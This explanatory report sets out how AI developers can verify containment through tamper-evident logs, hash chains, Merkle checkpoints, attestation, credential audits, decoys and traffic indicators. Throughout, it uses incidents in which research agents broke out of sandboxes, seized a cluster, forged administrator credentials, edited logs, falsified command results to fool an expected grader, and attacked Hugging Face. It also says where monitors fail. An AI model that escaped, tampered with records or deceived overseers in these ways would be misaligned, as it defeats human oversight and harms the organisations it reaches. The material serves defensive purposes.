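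Faults continue to turn up in parts of the seL4 kernel that its proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors was complete in 2026. A later release, which followed an audit of code outside the proofs, fixed problems in unverified configurations. Anthropic had reported some of these problems. They do not count against the proofs, but a developer that announced "our kernel is proved secure" would also have to say which configuration it runs.

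Murray and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence about the kernel, but not an "iron-clad" statement that it is secure in general. In practice, the result lets evaluators concentrate on checking its assumptions. A developer that used such a kernel could add those assumptions to its settings check, for instance by confirming before each run that the interrupts are off and that no unapproved device can reach memory.

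### Why a passed test expires

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the sandbox, because the next model may be better at getting out. The UK institute's results on the Zero Energy cybersecurity test show how quickly this can happen. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every attempt. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute reported in December that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, in all 12.

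The conditions favored the models. Their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the misconfiguration gave them a better starting position than the institute intended. Breaking into a simulated company is also a different task from getting out of a sandbox. But the institute regards the results as a minimum, and better tools or larger budgets could improve the models' performance. Both successors of one model got through a network that had stopped the earlier model every time, so anyone reporting a test result should always name the model tested.

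Gradual progress on other tests may give little warning of a sudden jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on a set of hacking challenges. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. A developer with only those figures could not have predicted a jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy.

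Further training can change a model's behavior without changing its name. According to OpenAI, research agents found a new way to exchange messages on July 8, and they had been trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access through the package service. That training may have given them practice at looking for such openings. A test of an earlier version would not have covered anything they learned later.

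Each test record should state the model version, its tools, the time it had and the sandbox version, and the result should lapse when any of these changes for the worse. Developers could base the rest of their retesting schedule on the NRC's older, prescriptive one for nuclear plants. Under that schedule, operators test the whole reactor containment three times in ten years, most seals and valves at least every two years, and air locks every six months. They also retest the affected area after a major modification. If the whole containment fails two tests in a row, operators must test it at every refueling shutdown or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until it passes two in a row.

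The NRC also lets plants choose to set the interval between tests based on past performance. AI developers should not copy this, because a sandbox's good record comes from tests against models weaker than the next one, while the accident pressure a reactor building has to withstand is largely fixed. If the developer in the September example switches to a more capable version on September 20, its August escape trials cannot support its claim for the last eleven days of September.

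## Keeping records that the contained system cannot alter

Connection tests show whether a barrier held at the time of the test. Between tests, a developer depends on records, but a model that gets past the barrier may also reach the records of how it did so. The developer therefore needs records that the model cannot change and a way to detect missing entries.

### Where to write the log

A developer can record a model's activity inside the sandbox, on the host machine that runs the sandbox, on the network outside, or at the service the model contacts. Logs kept farther from the model are harder for it to alter, but they usually record less of what it was doing.

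| Position of the log | What it shows | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Commands, files and running programs | Loss of the outside network | A model that controls the sandbox; a reset that wipes it |
| Host machine | When each sandbox starts and stops, and what it asks of the host | A model that controls everything inside the sandbox | A model that breaks out onto the host |
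| Network outside | Time, addresses and size of each connection | Takeover of the sandbox and its host | A route that bypasses the logging point; takeover of the network's own controls |
| Service at the far end | What arrived and what it did there | Takeover of all the developer's machines | A service nobody thinks to ask; a model that takes over the service too |

OpenAI's agents found logs of their own actions inside their containers, and METR reports that they commonly edited these logs. The edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. One agent had worked this out and described the files in its reasoning as "Not source of truth." A log inside the container is still worth keeping, because any disagreement with a log kept outside is a sign that something is wrong.

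A log stored on the host machine is safe only while the model has no access to that machine. On July 19, agents broke out of one of the package service's containers, took full control of the host machine, and then gained administrator rights over a whole cluster. They could then have altered any log stored only in that cluster. Unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions triggered the alert that day. OpenAI now plans to monitor identity, network and control systems to the same standard across its research environments, and to put more sensors on hosts to detect programs that gain extra privileges.

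A network log still works if the model controls both the sandbox and the host, but it usually can't show the content of encrypted traffic. It also attributes each connection to the machine that made it, so when agents connected outside the network through OpenAI's package service, a log at the network's outer edge would have shown the service's address, not the agents'.

The target of an intrusion can have good evidence when the developer has none. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents on July 16, three days before the alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the company's timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reconstruction came from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox they had been using.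 The agents had full control there, so these logs were no safer from them than the ones in their own containers, and survived because the agents left them behind.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases on July 20 by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. Matching records from two organizations are much stronger evidence than either organization's records alone, because an intruder would have had to alter both in the same way.

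The developer should copy each entry out of the sandbox as soon as it exists, to storage where entries can be added but not changed. The people and programs that administer the sandbox should not be able to administer that storage. The developer should also save the old records before repairing anything. OpenAI preserved its package service's old storage before rebuilding the service, which then started without the messages that agents had left on the old one.

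### Falsified results in the transcripts

A recorder that the model cannot alter may still receive false information. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, reported that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) were partly falsified. Each shows a command followed by a result that the command did not produce. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The false results came from machines the agents had tampered with, and were recorded in the transcripts like any other result.

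The agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI was not running such a grader. In the cases METR saw, the agents were not trying to fool people. This matters little for containment, because a monitor that searches transcripts for leaks would read the same false results.

The small tests that METR found were easy to spot, but there were probably more falsifications. The search that produced the figure of 96 missed several cases METR knew about from other evidence, and an earlier search for deception found none of the falsified results. METR also acknowledges that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. It considers such tampering unlikely because it would then expect to see some cases of intermediate severity, and it saw none. The argument is reasonable, since the agents developed their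 methods together and shared them on a message board. However, METR did not search the board thoroughly for signs of more ambitious tampering, and its investigation covered events only up to July 13, six days before agents took over the cluster.

METR's copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. It thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board much, but it cannot rule out that they did.

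Some transcripts also had gaps because containers occasionally reset, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript. By one of METR's estimates, resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Some agents considered causing a reset on purpose to get rid of evidence. METR found no sign that any of them succeeded, but a successful reset could have erased the evidence of the attempt.

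A developer can catch some false results by checking them against something the model does not control. If a transcript shows a 40-megabyte download, the package mirror's log should show one of the same size. In one of the tests METR describes, the command should have created a file but didn't, so anyone who compared the transcript with the disk could have noticed that the file was missing. The check works only for actions that leave a trace outside the transcript.

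### Hash chains

Once an accurate entry is in the log, the developer needs to be able to show that nobody has changed it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. Most such logs use a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one.

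In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together. If *H* is the hash function and *hₙ* is the fingerprint of entry *n*, then

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, entry *n*).

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, a firewall logs how many kilobytes each connection sent. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the kilobytes and keeping the last two digits. The starting fingerprint is 0.

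| Entry | Kilobytes sent | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 3 becomes 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 × 3 + 40 = 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 95 | 76 × 3 + 95 = 323 | 23 | 43 |
| 4 | 8 | 23 × 3 + 8 = 77 | 77 | 37 |

Entry 3 records a leak, and an intruder changes the 95 to 15 to make the leak look smaller. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets the fingerprint 43 for that entry, but the log has 23. The intruder can replace the 23 with 43, but then entry 4 should have the fingerprint 37, and the log has 77. To hide the change, the intruder has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 3 to the end of the log.

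A computer can recompute the fingerprints in an altered log almost instantly, so a hash chain protects very little if the only copy is on a machine the intruder controls. Somebody else has to hold a recent fingerprint. If a partner company has recorded that entry 4 ended in 77, a log that now ends in 37 must have been changed. The partner's record also protects against deletion of the last entry, because the three remaining entries would still form a valid chain and only the partner would know there had been a fourth.

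The toy function is easy to fool because it has only 100 possible fingerprints. Changing the 95 to 195 gives 423, which also ends in 23, so nobody would notice the change. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

### Merkle trees and published checkpoints

To check an early entry in a hash chain against the final fingerprint, an auditor has to work through every later entry. That is slow, and the developer may not want to hand over those entries, since transcripts can contain confidential material. A *Merkle tree*, devised by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems.

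The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left, called the root. With eight entries there are four pairs, then two groups of four, then the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor that entry and three fingerprints: those of entry 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. The auditor calculates entry 3's fingerprint, combines it with the other three in the same way, and checks that the result matches the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

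Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. The copy of the message board that METR worked with had about 1.2 million entries, and 21 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes in total, would be enough to prove that any one entry was in that copy.

The developer can publish the root at regular intervals, along with the time and the number of entries. Each of these *checkpoints* commits the developer to everything logged so far. Anyone with two checkpoints can ask for a short proof that the later log begins with the entire earlier log, unchanged. Public logs of website security certificates work this way.

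The longer the interval between checkpoints, the more of the log an intruder can rewrite. If the developer publishes a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, an intruder who takes over the log server at 14:50 can rewrite everything logged since 14:00 without contradicting any published checkpoint. Recipients should also compare their checkpoints with each other, because a dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different audience.

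These measures cannot detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If OpenAI had kept its transcripts in a Merkle tree with published checkpoints, "SPOOFTEST" would have passed every check, because that was what the recorder received. The measures also cannot reveal events that were never recorded, such as a leak over a route that the firewall does not log.

### Heartbeats and sequence numbers

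An hour without entries in a firewall log could mean that nothing tried to connect or that the logging had stopped. To help distinguish the two, the recorder can write a short entry, called a *heartbeat*, at fixed intervals even when there is nothing else to record. Missing heartbeats then indicate a problem with the logging, and numbering them helps to show what went wrong.

A recorder that writes a numbered heartbeat entry every minute should produce 43,200 of them in the 30 days of September. Suppose the log has only 43,140, so an hour is missing. If the numbers jump from 20,100 to 20,161, the recorder was working, and the missing entries got lost on the way to the log or somebody deleted them. If number 20,101 follows number 20,100 but is 61 minutes later, the recorder had stopped.

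OpenAI's agents used heartbeats too. One of them set up automatic messages to the message board so that if the messages stopped, the others could tell that a container had reset.

A heartbeat shows that the program sending it is running, but the rest of the logging may have failed. A prober gives better evidence if somebody checks that each refused attempt appears in the log, since this tests the whole route from the firewall to the storage. A model that controls the recorder can also keep the heartbeats going while it deletes other entries. METR found agents reasoning about how to fake the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure runs. The prober and the log check should therefore run on machines that the model cannot reach.

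Sequence numbers would also have made the container resets easier to see. If a run goes back from step 500 to step 480 and continues, a log that received each step as it happened will contain two different versions of step 481. A reader can see the reset and the 20 steps missing from the transcript.

Each entry also needs an accurate time so that investigators can match it with entries in other logs. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from points where the time appeared in a transcript, for instance because an agent had asked its computer for the date. When METR tested the method on known times, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An investigator could not rely on such estimates to match a suspicious connection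 at 03:14 with the action that caused it.

### Attestation

An auditor who trusts the log's fingerprints still has to rely on the developer's claim about which program wrote the entries. Attestation can provide evidence for that claim, because the hardware signs the report. The machine needs a security chip, or a protected part of its processor, that keeps a signing key secret from other software. The process has five steps.

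1. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The sequence might run from the built-in firmware to the operating system and then to the recorder and its settings. The chip combines the fingerprints into a single value in the same way as a hash chain. Software can add to this value but cannot set it back without restarting the machine.
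2. The auditor sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip signs the combined value together with the random number. Without the random number, somebody could send an old report from a day when the machine was clean.
4. The auditor checks the signature, using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and checks that the random number is the right one.
5. The auditor compares the combined value with the one that the approved software and settings should produce. A change to any measured file or setting would give a different value.

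The signature is weak evidence if someone else can use the key. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials. They then made their own credentials, which the service accepted as genuine. A key is much harder to steal if it never leaves the chip.

Someone also has to confirm whose key it is. OpenAI's agents discovered this problem on July 13, after one of them had accidentally impersonated another on the message board. At least 19 agents began publishing keys and signing their messages, but METR points out that only the first message claiming a key tied it to an agent. In attestation, the manufacturer's certificate provides that link. METR also found an agent that appeared to act on a signed message without checking the signature. A developer makes the same mistake if it collects attestation reports without comparing them with the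 expected values.

The main limit is that the chip measures software only as it loads. An intruder who takes over the machine an hour later can still get a clean report from the chip. The agent that took over its virtual machine on July 9 did so while the machine was running, so an attestation of how the machine had started would probably still have matched. Some systems keep fingerprinting programs as they load, which would reveal a new program but might miss a change to one already in memory.

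A matching value also shows only that the machine started with approved software. OpenAI's package service had flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about, and an attestation would have confirmed that the flawed version was running. If the approved settings leave an internet connection open, attestation will confirm those settings too. Each attestation covers one machine, so a firewall on a separate device needs its own.

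The developer can reduce these risks by restarting each machine from a clean copy before every run and requesting a new report. It should also keep the recorder on a machine that never runs the model's code, where there is less opportunity for a takeover after start-up.

### Continuity of knowledge

Even with these measures, a recorder will sometimes fail, and the developer has to decide what the gap means. Nuclear inspectors have rules for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can't keep an inspector next to every container, so its inspectors measure the material, seal the container and often leave a camera. As long as the seal and the recordings are intact, the agency has what it calls *continuity of knowledge* and can rely on the earlier measurement without repeating it.

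When inspectors return, they have to examine the container and how the seal is attached to it, as well as the seal itself, because someone could have cut a hole in the back of the container without breaking the seal. Similarly, an unbroken hash chain is evidence of containment only if the log covered every path out.

IAEA equipment can also report on its own condition at regular intervals, so that the agency learns of a failure or tampering in time to act. If someone compromises a component critical to a device's security, the agency cannot use that device's data to draw conclusions. By that standard, a developer could not use the 96 transcripts with falsified results as evidence that those runs stayed contained, even though most of their content is probably accurate.

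If a seal is broken or a recording is blank, inspectors verify the material again, because neither by itself means that someone has taken any. Where verifying it again would be difficult, the agency normally applies two measures from the start, such as a seal and a camera, to make it less likely that inspectors will need to.

The doubt remains if inspectors cannot go back. According to Georgia Tech, after North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data, and they were no longer confident that they knew what was happening at the facilities.

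A gap in the records is harder for an AI developer to repair than for nuclear inspectors. Inspectors who find all the plutonium still in its container know that nobody took any during the gap. Model weights remain on the server even if somebody has copied them, so only another record covering the same period can fill the gap. A second, independent log is therefore even more useful to an AI developer than a second measure is to the IAEA.

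The developer should look for gaps in the records while it can still investigate them. Some IAEA systems automatically compare the operator's declarations with data from the agency's own equipment before a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. For an AI developer, the equivalent step is deleting a sandbox after a run. Before deleting it, the developer should check that all the heartbeats arrived and that the transcript agrees with the network log. If either check fails, it should keep the sandbox, which may be the only remaining evidence.

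Suppose the developer in the September example runs this check and finds that its firewall log, which it had believed complete, has no heartbeats from 02:10 to 03:25 on September 17. Fourteen of the 1,300 runs it could still include in its claim were active during that gap. The developer asks its cloud provider for traffic records. If they cover those 75 minutes and show no forbidden connections, it can keep the 14 runs and cite the provider's records for the gap. If there are no such records, it has to remove the 14 runs, which leaves 1,286.

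The developer also has to consider later runs, since something that got in or out during the gap could have changed the machines. It can verify the machines again, as an inspector would. If it restarted them from a clean copy, replaced their credentials and repeated the connection tests before the next run, the gap affects only the 14 runs. Otherwise, every later run on those machines started from an unchecked state.

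## Showing that only permitted users had access

The records in the September example show where the model's data went, but not who was using the model, which a developer must show to support a claim that only permitted people and programs had access. A contained model isn't supposed to contact outside systems, so a forbidden connection is easy to spot in a firewall log. An access restriction lets some users through and recognizes them by a *credential*, such as a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of identity. If someone else presents a valid credential, the system writes the same log entry as it would for the owner. A tamper-evident log only preserves that entry, so the developer needs other evidence to link it to a person.

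The evidence also depends on what the restriction protects. Every request to a model on the developer's servers leaves a log entry, but someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without leaving any more entries. For weights, the developer therefore has to account for every time someone read the files, and can also check outbound traffic for signs of copying.

### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos

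In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. The report relied on an unnamed source and documents. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One such demonstration disproves a claim that only permitted users have access.

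According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and kept to harmless tasks such as building simple websites. A monitor looking for cyberattacks would not have flagged this use.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same incident, though the two accounts differ in some details. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning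 of it, but detection took weeks and depended on an outsider.

In April, Anthropic said it had no indication that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. By August it had concluded that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Those conclusions concern barriers other than the restriction on who could use the model, which had already failed. Ruling out that others had used the same route would have been harder. If a contractor's friend had used the same key, the requests would have looked like the contractor's own.

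A developer can answer suspicions of unauthorized access only if it can account for each use of its model. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said that if a random online forum had got access to Mythos, China already had too. He inferred this from the weakness of the barrier and offered no direct evidence. In June, Fortune (2026) listed "concerns about unauthorized Chinese access" among the reported reasons why the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

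In a threat intelligence report from September, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" in cases from December 2025 through August 2026. This finding is compatible with the April incident because it is about what people did with the models, not whether they had permission to use them.

### Listing accounts, keys and copies

The developer starts by listing every account and key that can reach the restricted model or its files. It should take the list from the systems that enforce the restriction, because a list of people who are supposed to have access will leave out forgotten accounts. The list should include automated programs and administrators who can grant themselves access.

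Giving partners access makes the list of permitted users much longer. Lindner estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had permitted access to Mythos, and considered a leak nearly inevitable. A simple calculation supports this. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of lending or losing a credential during the period, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 98% for 20 people and about 14% for 2,000.

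A complete list of users may still include people who should not have been given access. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. Anthropic could therefore have matched every request to a named contractor without knowing whether that contractor was safe to admit.

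The developer also has to list every copy of the weights, including backups, copies on partners' machines and checkpoints (versions saved during training). OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how easily a developer can overlook one. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind the intrusion were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down their weights. Two days later, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On July 29, it identified another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down too.

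A claim that the whole family was shut down would therefore have been false for six days. The checkpoint may have been easy to overlook because it added so little to the family's total traffic. OpenAI afterwards moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

A developer can look for forgotten copies by searching its storage for files with the same fingerprint as the known weights, though further training or a change of file format changes the fingerprint. It can also use its training records to find every model that started from a restricted checkpoint, then check which models each cluster is running. If only one of these searches finds a copy, the other is incomplete.

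### Matching each use to a person or program

The developer then tries to match each use in the log to one person or program on the list of permitted users. For an automated run, it can compare the time and credential with the schedule of runs. For an employee, it can check whether that person had signed in on a company laptop, preferably with a physical security key, which is hard to lend or copy remotely.

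To show that only permitted users had access, each program needs its own credential. OpenAI's network controls were supposed to address "insufficient attribution" of what models did on the network. But many runs shared a login for the package service, which hid which run was acting. Network addresses and times might still identify the right run, if other machines recorded them and the service did not combine traffic from several runs.

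After OpenAI rebuilt the service, new runs no longer had the shared login, but three days later agents obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Separate logins help show who made a request only if the service also refuses requests made without one. One change Anthropic made this year requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which should make it easier to tell which program made a request.

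The developer can also send each person a monthly list of the sessions under their name and ask them to confirm that the sessions were theirs. This may reveal a stolen credential but is unlikely to reveal a lent one, because the lender will probably confirm every session. Lending is a relevant risk because the Mythos group included a contractor.

### New accounts and changed permissions

An intruder with enough privileges can have the system issue a new credential instead of stealing one. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The software accepted all of them as valid. They would not have been on a list of accounts from the start of the month, and a list from July 19 might have included them as if they were legitimate.

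The developer should therefore compare each day's accounts with the previous day's and check that every change has written approval. It should keep the approvals in a separate system, so that an intruder who can create an account cannot also approve it. Agents created two accounts with administrator powers on June 26, but OpenAI's responders didn't find evidence of an unauthorized account until July 5, while investigating an outage. A daily comparison could have revealed the accounts more than a week earlier.

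Comparing lists of accounts will miss an account that someone creates and deletes between two checks, so the developer also needs the log of account changes. On July 19 an agent created an administrator account that responders deleted about eight hours later. The developer also needs to compare permissions and review the log of changes to them, because an existing account can gain the right to read weights without changing the list of accounts.

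Some intruders leave no account to find, such as the agents that used the package service's stolen signing key to make their own administrator credentials. The developer can detect such forgeries by comparing the credentials a service accepted with the records of those issued. If an accepted credential has no matching record, either it was forged or the records are incomplete.

### Withdrawing and reissuing credentials

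The developer should withdraw old credentials and issue new ones at regular intervals and after any suspected theft. This limits how long a stolen credential works. It also produces evidence. Once every permitted user has switched to the new credential, any attempt to use the old one needs an explanation, because it may come from a forgotten program or from someone who should never have had the credential.

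The replacement has to include the keys used to create other credentials. Agents stole the signing key on July 13, and agents in another run used it on July 19 to regain administrator access. The key would still have worked if OpenAI had changed only individual users' passwords in between. On July 19 agents also read 956 entries in a store of secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. After an intrusion like that, the developer has to replace every credential the intruder could have read, because a stolen credential leaves no trace until someone tries it.

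A developer cannot learn who used the old credentials by reissuing them. To show that only permitted users had access before the reissue, the developer still has to match past uses to those users.

### Explaining the uses that do not match

Suppose the developer in the September example also claims that only permitted users had access to the tested model. The developer gave each of its own 2,000 runs a separate API credential, the partner one key for all 400 of the partner's runs, and 25 employees individual accounts. The model's log for September contains 2,756 sessions.

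| Credential | Sessions | Matched at once | Explained later | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own runs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's key | 406 | 400 | 4 | 2 |
| Employees' accounts | 350 | 341 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 2,756 | 2,741 | 11 | 4 |

Four of the partner's six extra sessions were restarts recorded in its crash log. Seven of the employees' unmatched sessions came from a program that a researcher had scheduled under her own name, and the developer gives that program its own credential. Of the remaining four sessions, two used the partner's key when the partner had no run in progress, and two used an employee's account at night, from an address that the employee had never used before and could not explain.

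The developer has matched or explained 99.9% of the sessions, but it cannot claim that only permitted users had access. An intruder may need only one session, and that session would most likely be among the unexplained ones. The developer should withdraw both credentials, read the transcripts of the four unexplained sessions and publish the number of unexplained sessions with its claim. It can move the two night sessions to the "explained" column if it later traces them to the employee's phone using a record from the phone, not only the employee's guess.

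The 404 partner sessions that the developer did match are also weaker evidence than its own runs, because they match a company's schedule and the developer cannot tell which of the partner's employees held the key. A separate key for each person and each run would let the developer check who held it.

### Decoy credentials and files

Decoys reduce the need to distinguish permitted users from impostors, because any use of a decoy is suspicious. A decoy credential is one that no permitted person or program has reason to use, such as an administrator password left in a configuration file. A decoy file might look like a set of model weights. Some false alarms still occur, since a backup program may read every file in a folder and a curious employee may try a password.

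If the developer plants a different decoy in each place, the use of a decoy also shows where the intruder has been. For example, the developer could put a different decoy key in each partner's storage. If someone tries one of the keys, the developer knows which partner to contact. Decoys also need known-leak tests, in which the developer itself uses a decoy to check that the alarm still works.

What a developer can infer from a decoy that has triggered no alert depends on what the intruder wants. On July 10 one of OpenAI's agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials for other agents to use. An agent that behaves like this would probably try a decoy credential too, unless it recognized the decoy. The absence of an alert is therefore fairly good evidence that no such agent has searched that location since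 the developer planted the decoy there.

Decoys may not detect misuse by someone who already has a way in. The Mythos group had a working route to the model it wanted, so it had little reason to try a decoy password in a configuration file. An employee who is allowed to read the weights and copies them for someone else would have little reason to try one either.

Adding more decoys does not solve this problem. Suppose that half of all likely intruders search for credentials and have a 30% chance of touching each decoy, independently of the others, while the other half already have what they need and touch none. With five decoys, the developer would detect 83% of the searchers but only 42% of all intruders. With 20 decoys, it would detect nearly every searcher, but still only about half of all intruders. To find the rest, the developer still has to match each use to a person.

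## When a steady reading is evidence

Matching sessions to people, as in the September example, checks each use of a credential separately. A developer can also watch totals, such as the amount of data leaving a cluster each day, which a leak may change even if it used a valid credential. A *steady indicator* is a measured quantity that stays within its usual range over the period of the claim. It is evidence that nothing leaked only if a leak would have moved it outside that range, and every indicator misses some leaks.

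### Six indicators

| Indicator | What a leak would do to it | Leaks that would leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data volume | Raise the total by the size of the leak | Leaks smaller than the normal variation; data hidden in ordinary responses; copies carried out on a disk |
| Destinations contacted | Add an address | Leaks to a permitted address or through a permitted service |
| Blocked connection attempts | Raise the count while the model looks for a way out | A first attempt that succeeds; routes the firewall does not control |
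| Name lookups (requests to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address) | Add unfamiliar names or many more requests | Connections straight to a numerical address; lookups that a permitted service makes |
| Accounts | Add an account or widen its permissions | Use of stolen, lent or forged credentials |
| Entries in shared caches | Add entries or change their contents | Reading; entries that someone deletes between two checks |

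Outbound volume is most useful for protecting model weights, because they are so large, and much less useful for showing that a model stayed in its sandbox. On July 12, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used the package service to fetch a private 731 MB file from outside. Requesting such a file adds almost nothing to outbound traffic, but a list of the addresses the package service contacted could have shown a new one.

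A new destination for outbound traffic stands out only if the usual list is short. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, so each permitted destination needs a deliberate exception. GitLab's *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, a Japanese-language post, describes normal traffic to package services as monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and few failed requests. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound flows, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and calls to administrative functions.

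Counting cache entries can miss a change in what they contain. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories (separate storage areas in the package service) that agents had used for messages. If agents had created most of them, a daily count of repositories would have risen. But agents also stored their own content in the cache under the name of a trusted item, which might not change the number of entries. A developer can detect this by comparing each entry's fingerprint with the approved one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run the substituted item.

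For each path on its list, the developer should name an indicator that would change if there were a leak over that path. If it can't name one, steady readings are not evidence about that path.

### Conditions for steadiness to count

A steady reading counts as evidence if:

1. the indicator responds to a leak of the size that matters;
2. a test has shown that the sensor works;
3. the contained system cannot set the reading;
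4. the baseline comes from a time when nothing was leaking.

Indicators differ in sensitivity. A single forbidden connection adds an address to the list of destinations, but even a forbidden transfer of several gigabytes may fall within the normal variation of the daily traffic total.

A broken sensor can give a steady reading, often zero or the last value it recorded. Heartbeats may not reveal this, but a known-leak test should, because sending out 50 GB of harmless data ought to raise the outbound total by the same amount. Alert counts need testing too, because alerts can stop without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, where one setting turned off both a safety filter and the logging of its flags for eleven months.

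A contained system can influence a reading without touching the sensor. An intruder that controls a server can send out 5 GB of weights a day and keep total traffic the same by sending 5 GB less of something else. To catch this, the developer can use records the server doesn't control, such as the number of user requests, to estimate how much traffic there should be. Training can cause a similar problem. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags it, it may learn to avoid the flag but keep the behavior. Anthropic says it modified the escape classifier in its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the classifier.

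The fourth condition is easy to break by accident. If weights were already leaking at 5 GB a day when the developer measured its baseline, it will treat the leak as normal. A June 2026 baseline for OpenAI's package service would have included the agents' messages, which began in May. It is safer to measure a newly built environment before any model runs in it, then add the traffic expected from the permitted tasks.

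### Movements with more than one explanation

A fall in blocked connection attempts can have harmless or worrying causes. Suppose a firewall logs about 40 blocked attempts a day for eleven days and then none. The model may have moved on to a task that needs no outside access, the firewall may have stopped logging, or the model may have found an open path and stopped trying the closed ones. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent, which then got out by another route. A count of its blocked attempts could have stopped rising just as the leak began.

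The log entries for the developer's own prober can help distinguish these cases. If they are missing too and the prober's requests are reaching the outside server, the firewall has let them through. If the entries are missing and nothing is reaching the server, the log has probably failed. If the entries are all there, the developer should look for new destinations, larger transfers through permitted services and changes in the model's tasks.

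Blocked attempts may rise because a model is trying harder to get out, or because someone installed a program that checks for updates. Finding the source of a rise does not show that it is harmless. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of machines inside its research environment. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using the package service for messages and as a route through the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

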